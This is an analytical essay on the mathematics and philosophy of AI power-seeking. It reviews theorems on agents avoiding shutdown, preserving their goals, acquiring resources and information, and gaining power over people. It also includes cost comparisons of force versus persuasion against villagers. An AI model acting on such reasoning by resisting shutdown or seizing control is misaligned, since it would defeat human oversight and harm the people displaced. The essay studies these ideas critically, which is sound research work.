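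The proofs also depend on conditions that the real world rarely meets. They assume that the agent can see everything relevant, that the number of states is finite, and that the agent finds the best policy. The map must contain exact copies of its own parts, a condition that irregular chance events can easily break. Turner and colleagues expect their main conclusions to generalise, but say they haven't proved that superintelligent agents will seek power. Tarsney adds that results which rely on substantial assumptions about goals or the environment give only limited support to a claim about agents in general.

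### Agents that are not optimal

The swap in the proof works if changing the agent's goal redirects its behaviour, even if the agent isn't good at anything. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extends the result to any decision procedure with this property, called retargetability. A parameter here is any setting that affects what the procedure decides, such as a reward function.

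In a simplified version of Pac-Man, the player can die, eat a cherry or eat an apple. Suppose these outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0, so that dying is best. Swapping the numbers for dying and the cherry makes the cherry best, and swapping those for dying and the apple makes the apple best. Of the six ways to arrange the numbers, dying is best in two and staying alive is best in four.

Their theorem generalises this count. If every setting that leads to one set of outcomes has n rearrangements that lead to another set, and no two settings share any of these rearrangements, then at least n times as many settings lead to the second set. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, going down is one of the player's five possible first actions. For an agent that takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward, at least four times as many settings favour some other action as favour going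 down. The theorem doesn't apply to an agent that always goes down, whatever its settings, because that agent isn't retargetable.

The result covers far more agents than the earlier one, but it also shows how little "tends to" can mean. One example is a procedure with a dial numbered from 1 to 6. Pac-Man dies at 1 and lives at every other number. The procedure has no goals, but it still tends to keep its options open in this sense, because five of the six settings keep Pac-Man alive. The count adds nothing for someone who can see the dial, since the setting already determines whether he lives.

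Turner and Tadepalli speculate that a highly capable agent trained with reinforcement learning may develop internal goals, and that different reward settings would give it different ones, much as altering a person's reward circuitry would change their priorities. If so, most settings would produce agents that seek power. Turner and Tadepalli add that a trained agent's goal need not be the reward function itself.

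Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, take into account what can be inferred about an agent's goals from its training. They define the training-compatible goal set as all the goals consistent with the rewards the agent received in training, and assume that the agent learns one of these. Under some simplifying assumptions, they prove that an agent in a new situation where it can either shut down or avoid shutting down is likely to avoid shutting down.

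Training might leave room for goals that favour avoiding shutdown. Suppose an agent has always worked in a warehouse where nobody could switch it off, and it has learned to put every box on the right shelf. Many goals would explain this behaviour, and they may lead to different actions when somebody reaches for a switch. If we count all of these goals equally, we are again comparing one shutdown state with many alternatives. This use of counting is more realistic because it covers only the goals that training left open, but the result still depends on whether those goals are equally likely.

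### From avoiding shutdown to taking over

Thorstad doesn't dispute the mathematics. His first objection is that the results don't address the claim that the argument about catastrophe needs, which is that many agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Resistance to shutdown answers the suggestion that people could just turn off an AI system that was already trying to disempower humanity, but it doesn't show that a system would try to do so.

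Turner and colleagues go further in their discussion, conjecturing that patient optimal agents will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. But they say they don't yet formally understand when POWER-seeking policies disempower other agents. Thorstad finds no real argument for the conjecture. An agent could seek POWER in order to save whales, since that only requires putting itself in a better position to reach its goals. Preferring to keep some options open is also much weaker than wanting every resource that might add another option.

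The second objection is the Dreamland example, which replaces shutdown with a large network of harmless states. If Dreamland has 97 states where the agent could settle and the two rooms have three between them, a patient agent with random rewards would go to Dreamland about 97% of the time.

Dreamland would be a less complete solution in practice than in the model, which assumes that nobody outside can interfere. In practice, an agent that wanted to count sheep would need to keep running, so it would have a reason to stop people from switching off its computer. This makes Dreamland less useful as a safety measure but doesn't weaken it as an objection.

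Thorstad's third objection concerns what we can learn about an actual agent from rearranged goals. Suppose an agent values shutdown at 3, the start at 0, the left room's entrance at 0 and its two inner states at 2 each, and the right room's entrance at 0 and its two inner states at 1 each. A patient agent with these values shuts down. Swapping the 3 with a 1 in the right room makes it go right, and swapping the 3 with a 2 in the left room makes it go left. There are 1,680 different ways to arrange these eight values. If the agent cares only about its long-run average reward, shutdown is the single best choice in 321 of them, or about 19%.

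Most rearrangements do favour a room, but the agent acts on the values it has, and Thorstad asks why we should think it could easily have had the others. He compares a person who can help an old lady cross the street or rob her, and who values these at 1 and −100. Swapping the numbers describes someone who enjoys robbing old ladies. If blackmail and murder are added to the options, only a quarter of the rearrangements favour helping, but the person is no more likely to do harm, because their values came from their upbringing and moral understanding and don't depend on the number of bad alternatives.

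Turner and colleagues partly anticipated this. They note that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, so some rearrangements are more likely than others, but reply that it may still be hard to find a reward function that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. Krakovna and Kramar's result gives this reply some support, since training may settle an agent's values in familiar situations and leave them open in new ones. Thorstad would answer that a decent person knows not to rob someone on a street they have never visited. The disagreement is then about how well good values carry over to new situations, which counting possible goals can't settle.

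### Turner's change of mind

Turner once drew much stronger conclusions from this work. In a 2022 doctoral dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner predicted that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive to take over the world, and estimated about a 70% chance that misaligned AI would wipe out humanity within fifty years.

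In May 2023 Turner added a warning to the top of the explainer with the candy and the hug. He still thought the post was beautiful and its narrow technical claims correct, but he now called it "practically irrelevant to alignment". He mainly objected that it gave a badly unrealistic picture of what reward functions do. The theorems treat reward as what the agent wants. In much of modern reinforcement learning, the training process uses reward to strengthen some behaviours and weaken others, and the resulting agent may want something else or nothing in particular. Turner thought his work with Tadepalli treated reward more realistically.

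He later criticised arguments that count possible AI systems to predict what training will produce. Almost all the functions that fit a neural network's training examples give wrong answers on new ones, so someone who simply counted functions would predict that neural networks never generalise. They often do, because training doesn't pick functions at random. Reading the theorems about power as forecasts has the same problem, because they count goals equally, while the probability that an AI system will have a particular goal depends on how people train it.

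Some readers thought Turner had overcorrected. One commenter on Turner's essay *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* pointed out that researchers design reinforcement learning algorithms to maximise reward, even if the algorithms do so imperfectly. The commenter argued that if perfect training would produce a misaligned system, we shouldn't expect flaws in training to fix it, any more than we should expect errors in our equations to get a rocket to the moon.

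That is a good reason not to dismiss optimal agents, particularly since some systems search ahead for actions that lead to high reward. But the argument assumes a system that would be misaligned if training worked perfectly. We can't tell from the theorems whether any given system is like that, because they cover all possible reward functions, and its developers will have chosen a particular one.

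## What follows when an agent's goals are unknown

The theorems of Turner and colleagues treat a goal as a reward that an agent collects at every step and adds up. Many goals, such as wanting one particular concert to go well, don't fit that description easily. Gallow and Tarsney each tested the claim about power with ordinary decision theory, which needs only a number for how much the agent likes each outcome. Both treat the agent's goals as a random draw because the observer knows nothing about them. They reach different conclusions about what the observer can predict, largely because they disagree about what counts as the same outcome.

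### Even odds between any two plans

Gallow uses the word "world" for a complete way that history could turn out. Sia's desires give every world a number, and she chooses the act with the highest expected utility. The random draw meets three conditions:

1. The observer expects the same number, on average, for every world.
2. A number is as likely to fall a given distance above that average as below it.
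3. An observer who learned Sia's numbers for some worlds would know nothing more about the rest.

Suppose an agent called Sia can either go on calculating digits of pi or stop to seize a power station. Every set of desires that favours seizing the power station has an equally likely mirror image that favours calculating pi. In the mirror image, each desire that was stronger than average is weaker than average by the same amount, and vice versa. Sia is therefore as likely to prefer one act as the other. The same is true of any two acts with different expected consequences.

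The result applies to complete plans, so it is consistent with the agent in the corridor taking the second door two times out of three. That agent chooses a door and then a prize, so it has three plans, one for each prize. Each plan is equally likely to be chosen over any other, but two of the three go through the second door.

Gallow also allows Sia to care about how an outcome comes about. She might dislike taking time away from calculating pi even if the power station would later give her more digits. Every act would then be the best one under some desires, so an observer can never rule any out. With n acts, each has a probability of at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ of being the best. That minimum is 25% for three acts and 12.5% for four. It holds because an act has an even chance of beating each rival, and an act that has beaten one rival is more likely to beat the next.

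### A bias towards predictable acts

When Sia has three or more acts to choose from, she can be more likely to choose some than others. Suppose the value she assigns to each world is drawn at random from the same bell curve. One act leads to a single world for certain, another to two equally likely worlds, and a third to four. The value of the four-world act is an average of four random numbers, so it will usually be near the middle. The value of the certain act is a single random number, so it is more often extreme. Since the best of three values tends to be an extreme one, Sia chooses the certain act with probability 38%, the two-world act with probability 33% and the four-world act with probability 29%.

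Gallow proves that, in general, the less an act leaves to chance, the more likely Sia is to choose it. The measure of how little an act leaves to chance is the square root of the sum of the squared probabilities of the worlds it could lead to, which is 1, 0.71 and 0.5 for the three acts above. The certain act is also the most likely to be the worst of the three, so Sia's preference for it doesn't come from a dislike of risk.

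This bias gives little support to Bostrom's list of instrumental goals. Gallow sees no reason why acquiring resources or technology would in general leave less to chance. Sia might leave more to chance by improving her own mind, because she can't foresee what she would choose afterwards. If she is a new and disruptive kind of agent, her survival may make history less predictable than her destruction would. A commenter on Gallow's draft asked whether the bias would favour eliminating other agents, since that would make the world more predictable. Gallow replied that a plan to eliminate them would depend on how they responded at each stage.

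The bias also depends on how finely the observer divides up the worlds. Suppose the four worlds that the least predictable act could lead to differ only in the position of a teaspoon. If Sia likes them all equally, averaging them changes nothing, and that act is as likely to be the best as the certain one. Another commenter on the draft objected to the third condition because similar worlds should have similar values. This is a strong objection, since every act leaves countless small details to chance. Gallow answered that his way of spreading probabilities over unknown desires was the most natural, and asked critics to propose a better one.

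### Keeping one's desires and keeping one's choices

The next bias partly supports Bostrom. Suppose Sia will later choose between two prizes, a and b. She can keep her present desires, or change them in a way that will make her choose a. Three worlds are possible: she keeps her desires and gets a, keeps them and gets b, or changes them and gets a. If each is equally likely to be her favourite, she keeps her desires with probability 2/3, because changing them leaves only one world within reach. The probability was 2/3 for the two doors for the same reason.

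The bias disappears when a change of desires is useful. Gallow imagines that Sia wants only to press a left-hand button as many times as possible. Pressing it makes her want to press the right-hand button instead, and pressing that one makes her want to press the left again. If she avoids the left button to protect her desires, she never presses it.

The last bias is towards acts that lead to more choices. Gallow illustrates it with Take or Wait, the game of daily prizes. Philosophers disagree about how a rational agent should make such a sequence of choices. A resolute chooser picks the best complete plan at the start and sticks to it. A sophisticated chooser works backwards, predicting what she will want to do later and choosing her best first step accordingly.

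With ten prizes, a resolute Sia chooses among ten plans, nine of which begin by waiting. A sophisticated Sia compares today's prize with the best of the other nine, and today's prize is better than all of them only one time in ten. Both wait with probability 9/10, but for different reasons, and Gallow warns that the strength of the bias may differ between them in other games.

An agent biased towards having more choices may risk its life to keep them. Suppose Sia can take a safe option, which keeps her alive and ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a 1/6 chance of dying. If she survives, she gets the same choice again. With two rounds available she has three plans: stop at once, play once and stop, or play twice. A resolute Sia, who sticks to the plan she chooses at the start, would play with probability 2/3 if she were equally likely to choose any plan. Gallow thinks a sophisticated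 Sia, who takes her later choices into account, would be somewhat more cautious. If the values she gives to the outcomes are drawn from the same normal distribution, working backwards from the second round gives a probability of 64%, which rises with the number of rounds. She is biased towards playing because the safe option leaves her no further choices.

Gallow doubts that any of this makes the elimination of humanity likely. Futures without people might involve fewer choices, because agents tend to force decisions on one another. In some futures, the absence of people might help Sia protect her desires, but people might also help her satisfy them.

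A further objection to the draft is that we can infer little about how plans begin from even odds between complete plans. Suppose an agent has ten moves and wants to turn a dial as far as possible in one direction, but we don't know whether that is left or right. Each move turns the dial by 1, but the agent can spend its first move getting a better tool, after which each move turns it by 10. An agent that wants to go right prefers ten small moves to the right over getting the tool and going left, and an agent that wants to go left has the opposite preference. If the two directions are equally likely, those two plans have even odds. But both agents would get the tool first, because it lets them turn the dial by 90 instead of 10.

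Gallow answered that plans involving better technology are more numerous but also less predictable, and that it was hard to say which bias was stronger. The dial example avoids that difficulty by breaking the third condition, because an agent that likes position 90 will also like 89. Most goals people have are like this, so the dial is a better guide to them than independent random numbers.

### Power as a set of lotteries

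Tarsney asks when an agent would choose more power. He compares positions by the lotteries that an agent could bring about from each, where a lottery is a set of outcomes with a probability for each. His results hold for any agent whose goals are drawn at random in a way that meets three conditions. Swapping the utilities of any two outcomes must leave the probability of a goal unchanged, every range of goals must have a nonzero probability, and the agent must not be indifferent between all outcomes. The utilities don't have to be independent of each other.

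One range of lotteries can be wider than another in several senses, and Tarsney defines four relations between positions X and Y.

| Relation | X gives more power than Y if | A random agent choosing between them |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | X offers every lottery that Y offers, and others too | is more likely to choose X |
| Interiority | every lottery in Y lies strictly inside the range of X, with room to move in all directions | chooses X with probability 1 |
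| Permuted inclusion | X would include Y, and more, if some outcomes traded places | is at least as likely to choose X |
| Permuted interiority | Y would lie strictly inside X if some outcomes traded places | is more likely to choose X |

Suppose X offers a violin or a bicycle and Y offers only the violin, so X includes every option in Y. An agent that prefers the bicycle chooses X. An agent that prefers the violin can get it either way, so it picks X or Y with equal probability. If the two preferences are equally likely, the probability that the agent chooses X is 3/4.

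To illustrate interiority, suppose that Y lets the agent choose any one of three prizes and raise its chance of getting it to 40%, leaving 30% for each of the others. X lets it raise that chance to 60%, leaving 20% for each of the others. An agent that values the prizes at 1, 0.5 and 0 gets an expected value of 0.55 from Y and 0.7 from X. Any agent that likes some prizes more than others will also do better on average with X.

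The permuted relations allow comparisons between positions that lead to different outcomes. In the corridor, neither door offers what the other does, but if the violin and the telescope traded places, the second door would include everything behind the first. The agent there is more likely to choose the second door, but permuted inclusion doesn't guarantee this. Tarsney gives a counterexample, here with prizes added:

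- Going up gives a violin with probability 1/2, a bicycle with probability 1/3 and a telescope with probability 1/6.
- Going down gives a choice. The violin, bicycle and telescope have probabilities of either 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6, or 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6.

Swapping the violin and the bicycle would turn the lottery at the top into one of the two at the bottom, so going down gives more power in this sense. But every agent that prefers the violin goes up and every agent that prefers the bicycle goes down, so an agent is equally likely to go either way. The extra lottery helps only agents that would have gone down anyway.

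Permuted interiority rules out such cases. Suppose Y is a fixed raffle with a 60% chance of the violin and a 20% chance of each of the other prizes. X lets the agent take the bicycle for certain, or a raffle with chances of 40%, 40% and 20% for the violin, bicycle and telescope, or one with chances of 20%, 40% and 40%, or any mixture of these. Every agent that likes the bicycle best chooses X. So do some that slightly prefer the violin. For example, an agent that values the violin at 1, the bicycle at 0.9 and the telescope at 0 gets 0.78 from Y and 0.9 from X. But an agent that wants only the violin gets 0.6 from Y and at most 0.4 from X, so X is more likely to be chosen but not certain to be.

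Tarsney can reach certainty where Gallow finds even odds because Tarsney's agents care only about final outcomes. The violin is the same outcome however the agent gets it. If each outcome included the route to it, no two positions would offer the same lottery, and inclusion and interiority would never apply. Tarsney's results are therefore strongest for agents that don't care how they get what they want.

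### Survival, information and resources

Tarsney argues that these relations cover several items on Omohundro's and Bostrom's lists. Staying alive gives an agent more power by inclusion if, by doing nothing, it could bring about whatever would happen without it. Staying alive usually gives it more power by interiority too, because a living agent could shift the probabilities a little in any direction.

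Staying alive may itself remove an outcome. Suppose people try to switch off an AI system that wants to finish its work but also wants its owners to decide when it runs. If it resists, it can no longer bring about the outcome in which it obeyed them. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) adds that survival can serve one of an agent's final goals without serving all of them together. Tarsney doesn't confuse the two, because his utilities already combine all of an agent's goals, but whether surviving keeps open every outcome that shutdown offers still depends on which outcomes we distinguish. None of his relations ranks Sia's safe option against the gun, since each option offers lotteries that the other lacks.

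The argument about information rests on a theorem, published by the statistician I. J. Good in 1967, that an agent never expects to do worse by making a free observation before it chooses. Torsell (2024) explains in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* that Frank Ramsey had proved a similar result in an unpublished note, and that the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published a related argument in 1931.

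Ahmed and Salow's *Don't Look Now* illustrates the theorem with a bet on the racehorse Red Rum that wins or loses a dollar. If the horse has an even chance of winning, the bet is worth nothing on average. A tipster is equally likely to forecast a win or a loss, and is right 80% of the time. Someone who bets only when the tipster forecasts a win gains an average of 60 cents on those bets. Since that forecast comes half the time, listening to the tipster is worth 30 cents on average.

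The proof works the same way. For each thing the tipster might say, the listener picks the best act given those words. No act chosen beforehand can do better in any of these cases, so listening is at least as good on average. It is strictly better unless the same act is best whatever the tipster says.

In Tarsney's terms, listening keeps every earlier lottery and adds a new one, with a 40% chance of winning, a 10% chance of losing and a 50% chance of neither. Tarsney extends this to some kinds of cognitive improvement, which let an agent learn more from evidence it already has. Gallow thinks Sia may be slightly less likely to improve her mind, because she can't predict what she will do afterwards. Tarsney's argument is better for an agent that cares only about final outcomes, because such an agent only needs to expect that its later choice will serve its goals, even if it can't predict that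 choice.

Good's theorem has exceptions. Gallow describes a game in which someone studied Sia's program yesterday and predicted whether she would hand over one paperclip today. If the prediction was yes, Sia has already received 100 paperclips. The predictor is never wrong, and Sia chooses the act she would be gladdest to learn she had chosen. If she knows the prediction, handing over the paperclip gains her nothing, so she will keep it and will have received nothing. If she doesn't know, she will hand it over, because doing so is a sign that she has the 100. A sophisticated Sia would give up 90 paperclips to avoid hearing the prediction and end up with 9. A resolute Sia would hear it without giving anything up, hand over the paperclip as planned, and end up with 99.

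Ahmed and Salow give a stranger exception, about a clock with one hand and 60 unmarked positions. An observer can judge the hand's position only to within one place. If the hand points to 53, the observer learns only that it points to 52, 53 or 54. Two of these are even, so the observer thinks an even number is 67% likely and pays 60 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if the number is even. The ticket loses because 53 is odd. When the number is even, the same reasoning leads the observer to buy a losing ticket on odd. Anyone who foresees this should refuse to look, even for free. Philosophers dispute the example's assumption that people can't always tell exactly what they have seen.

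In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz calls the theorem's conclusion clearly false. According to *Can free evidence be bad?*, the conclusion also fails for agents with imprecise beliefs or desires. These exceptions limit the claim that information is always a form of power, but they cast little doubt on ordinary cases such as a tip on a horse, where the tipster's opinion doesn't depend on what the listener will do and the listener knows what the tipster said.

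Tarsney is less confident about resources. Money, energy and computing power can raise an agent's chance of success at whatever it tries, which would give it more power by interiority. But he admits that this takes "quite a bit of idealization", because resources would have to help with every possible end. Under the same assumption, technology that gets more out of the same materials would also increase the agent's power.

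### Why keeping one's goals is different

Bostrom's remaining instrumental goal, keeping the same final goals, doesn't fit so easily. A paperclip maker that suddenly wants to destroy paperclips can still do everything it could do before, so it has the same set of lotteries but will choose a different one. Tarsney excludes such cases by assuming that agents are certain their utilities will stay the same.

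We can treat goal preservation as a form of power if we take the point of view of the agent before her goals change. With her present desires, Sia can get either a or b, but once she has changed them she will get a. From this point of view, her later self is a part of the world that she can control by keeping her desires as they are. But this treats one agent at two times almost as two agents, and only the earlier one has this power.

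Southan, Ward and Semler, in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that instrumental rationality requires an agent to keep its goals. They don't dispute that keeping a goal usually makes success more likely, but they argue that an agent that gives up a goal never fails to pursue a goal it has at the time. Suppose Marian needs two days to paint a wall blue, and will lose her wish to do so overnight unless she presses a button. If she doesn't press it, she paints on the first day and stops on the second, when she no longer wants a blue wall.

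A critic in an online discussion of the paper replied that Marian is wrong not to press the button, because she still wants a blue wall when she makes that choice and must press the button to get one. The critic is right about the kind of agent that Gallow and Tarsney describe, which judges future outcomes by its present desires. By Marian's numbers on the first day, the blue wall is better, so she should press the button. The argument about timing is more convincing for an agent that aims to satisfy whatever goal it has at each moment. Having a final goal does not determine which kind of agent a machine will be.

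### Is the result too easy?

If power means a larger set of options, it may seem obvious that agents would choose it. Gallow raised this objection to definitions of power as the ability to pursue one's ends without giving anything up. Tarsney replies that his definitions don't refer to the agent's own ends, so someone who doesn't know those ends can still use the definitions to make predictions. He admits that his first two results are elementary but argues that they still matter.

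The results are about more than breaking ties. In the interiority example, the agent gets 0.55 from the weaker position and 0.7 from the stronger one. If trying for the stronger position carries a risk of the worst outcome, worth 0, the agent will accept a risk of up to about 21%. Any agent that isn't indifferent between all outcomes will accept at least some risk for more power in this sense. The results also explain why survival and information belong on the same list of common means, which wasn't obvious from the lists themselves.

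This is a good answer to the charge of emptiness. A bigger difficulty is that the relations rarely apply, as Tarsney concedes, because almost every real choice closes off something that an alternative would have left open. He compares them to Good's theorem, which is informative even though information is almost never completely free. The comparison is fair when what the agent gives up is small next to the gain, as with a quick look at a train timetable. It is less helpful for an agent deciding whether to spend ten years building a fortune.

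### Two options that no ranking can order

A single number for power would solve this problem by ranking every position against every other. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking can do this and still predict what random agents will choose. With three outcomes, the proof compares two options:

- **Option A** lets the agent strike out one outcome. Each of the other two then has a probability of 1/2.
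- **Option B** lets the agent choose one outcome to have a probability of 3/5. Each of the other two has a probability of 1/5.

Suppose an agent values two of the outcomes at 1 and the third at 0. With A, it can strike out the third, so A is worth 1 to it, while B is worth only 3/5 + 1/5 = 4/5. An agent that values just one outcome at 1 and the others at 0 gets 1/2 from A and 3/5 from B.

A complete ranking has to place A above B, B above A, or the two level. Nearly all the random agents choose A if nearly all are easy to please, and B if nearly all are hard to please. Both kinds of draw treat the three outcomes alike, and the result holds even if we give every other goal a tiny probability. So ranking either option above the other is wrong for some kind of draw. Ranking them level also fails, because agents would have to be equally likely to choose A or B under every kind of draw.

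The two options are hard to compare because they give different kinds of control. Under A, the agent can avoid any one outcome but can't make any outcome more than 50% likely. Under B, it can make one outcome 60% likely but can't push any below 20%. An agent that likes most outcomes mainly wants protection against the worst, while an agent that likes very few wants the best chance of getting one of them. Bertrand Russell faced a similar difficulty in comparing two artists, one of whom painted well while the other got rich.

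Measures that assign a number to everyone's power avoid this problem only by relying on assumptions about goals. Tarsney mentions one that takes each possible set of outcomes, finds the highest probability that the agent can give to it, and averages the results. A scores about 0.69 and B 0.65, even though every agent that wants just one outcome would choose B. The POWER measure of Turner and colleagues instead averages over a particular distribution of goals. An agent prefers A whenever its second-favourite outcome is worth more than a third as much as its favourite, counting the least favourite as 0. If the utilities are independent and equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, two thirds of agents prefer A. If the utilities were distributed differently, most agents could prefer B.

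An observer who knows nothing about an agent's goals can't always say which of two positions the agent would find more powerful. Even a little knowledge helps, such as whether the agent is easy or hard to please. Tarsney concludes that a measure of power that predicts AI systems' behaviour in every case would have to take account of how the systems get their goals.

### Near-absolute power

The limit almost disappears when an agent can get nearly complete control. Tarsney defines absolute power as the ability to bring about any outcome with probability 1. An agent with this power can also bring about any lottery over outcomes, so no expected utility maximiser would do better with another option. The agent that is content with either of two outcomes would be just as happy with A, but the agent that wants only one would get 1 instead of 3/5.

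Real agents can't guarantee every outcome, but being able to make any outcome very likely is almost as good. Suppose an agent can make any one outcome 95% likely, with 2.5% for each of the others. Every agent with a preference prefers this to B. The agent content with two outcomes gets 0.975 from it, slightly less than the 1 it gets from A. But only agents whose second-favourite outcome is worth at least about 95% as much as their favourite would choose A, again counting the least favourite as 0.

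Tarsney adds that an agent might dislike seeking power in itself, however useful the power would be, so no one could predict with certainty that it would seek power. He thinks that if the observer knows nothing about the agent's goals, this dislike is no more likely than a liking for seeking power, so agents might still be more likely than not to seek it. That is reasonable for an agent whose goals are chosen at random, but developers don't choose goals that way, and they have good reason to train systems to dislike seeking power.

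Gallow says that an even chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be "more than enough to worry about". This is compatible with his argument against the stronger claim that catastrophe is the default outcome. The risk an agent will take depends on what it already has. Suppose an agent has B and can try to take complete control, and failure would leave it with something it values at 0. If it wants only one outcome, it should try when its chance of success is above 60%. If it is content with two, the threshold is 80%. If it already has A, it has nothing to gain by trying.

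An AI system far ahead of everyone else might have a 99% chance of success, and then even the agent with a threshold of 80% would try. If twenty equally strong rivals competed and only one could win, each would have about a 5% chance, and neither kind of agent would try. Tarsney therefore thinks the usefulness of power may be of little help in predicting how AI agents would behave in a world like ours, where even the most powerful people can't hope for absolute power and seeking more power often means giving up a quiet, private life.

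## Power over people and power over nature

The agents that Gallow and Tarsney describe can gain options without taking any from others. A better tool or a free forecast lets them bring about more things, and no one in the model opposes them. Arguments about dangerous AI need a further step, from wanting many options to wanting control over people. According to one well-known argument, that step is very small, because power over nature already is power over people.

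### Lewis and the conquest of nature

The British writer C. S. Lewis argued in lectures at the University of Durham in 1943, published as *The Abolition of Man* (1944), that power over nature is "a power exercised by some men over other men with Nature as its instrument". He considered three supposed victories over nature: the aeroplane, the wireless and contraception. Whoever makes or sells these things can withhold them, so buying an air ticket gives a passenger no power over who flies. The aeroplane and the wireless also make people targets for bombs and propaganda. A generation that uses contraception, above all for selective breeding, decides who will live after it.

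His complaint applied whoever owned the aeroplanes. If the public took over the factories, a government would hold the power instead. He worried most that one generation might learn to shape the minds of its descendants as it pleased. Those descendants would inherit better machines than anyone before them but have less power, because their ancestors would have chosen their desires for them.

The argument blurs the line Russell drew between power over people and power over matter, and it fits some discoveries much better than others. Someone who finds out that boiling makes water safe to drink gains power over nature, and once the neighbours know it too, nobody can withhold that power from them. But if one family pipes a village's only spring to its own land, everyone else must ask that family for water. If the village has ten springs, the others can use the remaining nine, so the family gains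 no such power. Power over nature becomes power over people when the agent controls something that others need or could be harmed by, and can decide who gets it.

An agent may therefore gain power over people without seeking it. A system that bought most of a region's electricity for its own calculations would have power over every hospital there, even if it never considered them. But this power would be a side effect, and Lewis's argument doesn't show that an agent would use it, or that it would seek power over people when it could get electricity elsewhere.

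### What people do that rivers don't

Unlike a river, the villagers along its banks can find out that an engineer plans to dam it, and they have plans of their own. They may go to court, block the road, sabotage the works or wait years for revenge. They may also offer to sell their land, work on the dam or suggest a better site, and the engineer can change their minds with a good argument.

These differences make people harder to control than things, but also more useful. An agent that dams a river has to maintain the dam, but one that subdues a village also has to keep watching the villagers, because they will look for weak points in its control. On the other hand, a willing worker can do almost any task and will notice problems that nobody mentioned. How an agent has reason to treat people depends on the part they play in its plans.

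| People as | Example | What the agent has reason to do | When the reason disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacles | Villagers who would stop the dam | Persuade, pay, evade or overpower them | They don't mind, or another site will do |
| Tools | Workers who could build it | Hire them or force them to work | Machines do the work for less |
| Resources | People whose land the reservoir would cover | Buy the land or seize it | Other land is cheaper |
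| Sources of further choices | An inventor who may think of a better turbine | Leave them free and trade with them | The agent can think of everything itself |

Almost every row of the table lists trade or persuasion beside force. People's effect on what an agent can achieve is therefore not enough reason for it to use force or manipulation. They must also be unwilling to agree to terms the agent would accept, and force or manipulation must leave the agent better off than the alternatives, even after allowing for resistance.

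Suppose the engineer can buy the villagers' consent for 30, or spend 10 on guards, build the dam without it, and risk sabotage that would cost 100. Force is cheaper if the chance of sabotage is below 20%. If the guards make sabotage impossible, the engineer saves 20 by ignoring the villagers, and only the engineer's scruples protect them. But an engineer who needs the same villagers to run the dam afterwards may well decide to pay.

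### When one agent's power costs another's

In Tarsney's pizza example, every friend has complete power over the toppings because the others would defer to whatever that friend asked for. Their shared tastes only explain why nobody uses this power. If one friend stops deferring and insists on mushrooms, the rest lose the power to order anything else. They will hardly notice if they wanted mushrooms anyway, but they will notice if the friend insists on olives instead. Tarsney leaves open when, in general, an agent that seeks power would have reason to disempower others.

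Power is rivalrous when agents have to share one outcome, or a supply of means that is too small for all their purposes. Two people who disagree about which pizza to order stop being rivals if they can order two. Agents can also be rivals when their goals don't conflict, as when a boatbuilder and a violin maker who have no opinion about each other's work compete for the last good spruce in the forest. This follows from the idea that some means serve almost any goal, because the more widely useful something is, the more agents will want it, and the sooner it is likely to run short.

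Stavrianos and Turner (2021), in *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, extended the formal measure of power to several agents. Turner had first thought of an agent's power as what it could enforce against everybody else's best efforts. The definition they settled on takes what the others are doing as fixed and asks how well the agent could do, averaged over its possible goals:

POWER(i, σ) = E[max fᵢ(tᵢ, aᵢ, σ₋ᵢ)], with the maximum taken over aᵢ.

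Here σ is the list of all players' strategies, and σ₋ᵢ is that list without player i's strategy. For player i, tᵢ is the goal, aᵢ is an available action, and fᵢ is the expected reward from that action. E is the average over possible goals.

For example, suppose two bakeries on one street have ten regular customers between them, and each baker can open early or late. The table gives the number of customers each gets, with the first baker's number first. Each baker's only possible goal is to get as many customers as they can.

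| | Second baker opens early | Second baker opens late |
|---|---|---|
| First baker opens early | 5, 5 | 8, 2 |
| First baker opens late | 2, 8 | 5, 5 |

If both bakers open late, each gets five customers, but either could get eight by opening early while the other still opened late. Each has a POWER of 8, so the total is 16, although there are only ten customers. When the first baker opens early, her POWER stays at 8 and the second baker's falls from 8 to 5. When he opens early too, his POWER stays at 5, hers falls to 5, and the total is 10.

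Stavrianos and Turner prove that in every game where the players' rewards always add up to the same number, total POWER is at least that number. This is because each player's best possible result is at least as good as the result they actually get, and the actual results add up to the constant. Total POWER equals the constant only when every player is already making the best reply to the others, which is called a Nash equilibrium. Otherwise, each mistake counts twice toward the total, once for the player who could correct it and once for the opponents who could profit from it. This excess disappears as players become more competent, so Stavrianos and Turner suggest that power will become scarcer as agents get smarter.

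One commenter found it odd that total power should be greatest when everybody plays badly. Turner thought our intuitions were at fault. His reply is reasonable as long as POWER isn't read as a share of a prize. It describes what each player could get if only that player improved, and the bakers can't both be the only one to improve.

Most dealings between people are not like this, because some outcomes are better for everybody than others. In the Prisoners' Dilemma, two players get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both betray the other, while a lone traitor gets 3 and the victim gets 0. If both cooperate, each could get 3 by switching to betrayal, so total POWER is 6. If both betray, neither can do better than 1, so each has less power than under cooperation and the total is 2.

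A follow-up post, *Game-theoretic Alignment in terms of Attainable Utility*, proposes a score for how far players' interests conflict. The score is the largest total reward they could reach together minus the sum of what each would get in their own favourite outcome. Friends with identical tastes score 0, the two prisoners score 4 − 6 = −2, and the bakers score 10 − 16 = −6. Adding one improbable jackpot to the game can change the score drastically, and the post leaves open how the score relates to scarce POWER. Stavrianos and Turner have therefore proved their result for games where every gain is somebody's loss, but it remains a conjecture for games with less conflict.

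OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment is an example of the extreme case, because one team's reward was always the opposite of the other's. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019) reports that the hiders learned to build shelters after about 25 million rounds, and the seekers learned to climb in with ramps after another 75 million. The hiders began locking the ramps away only ten million rounds later.

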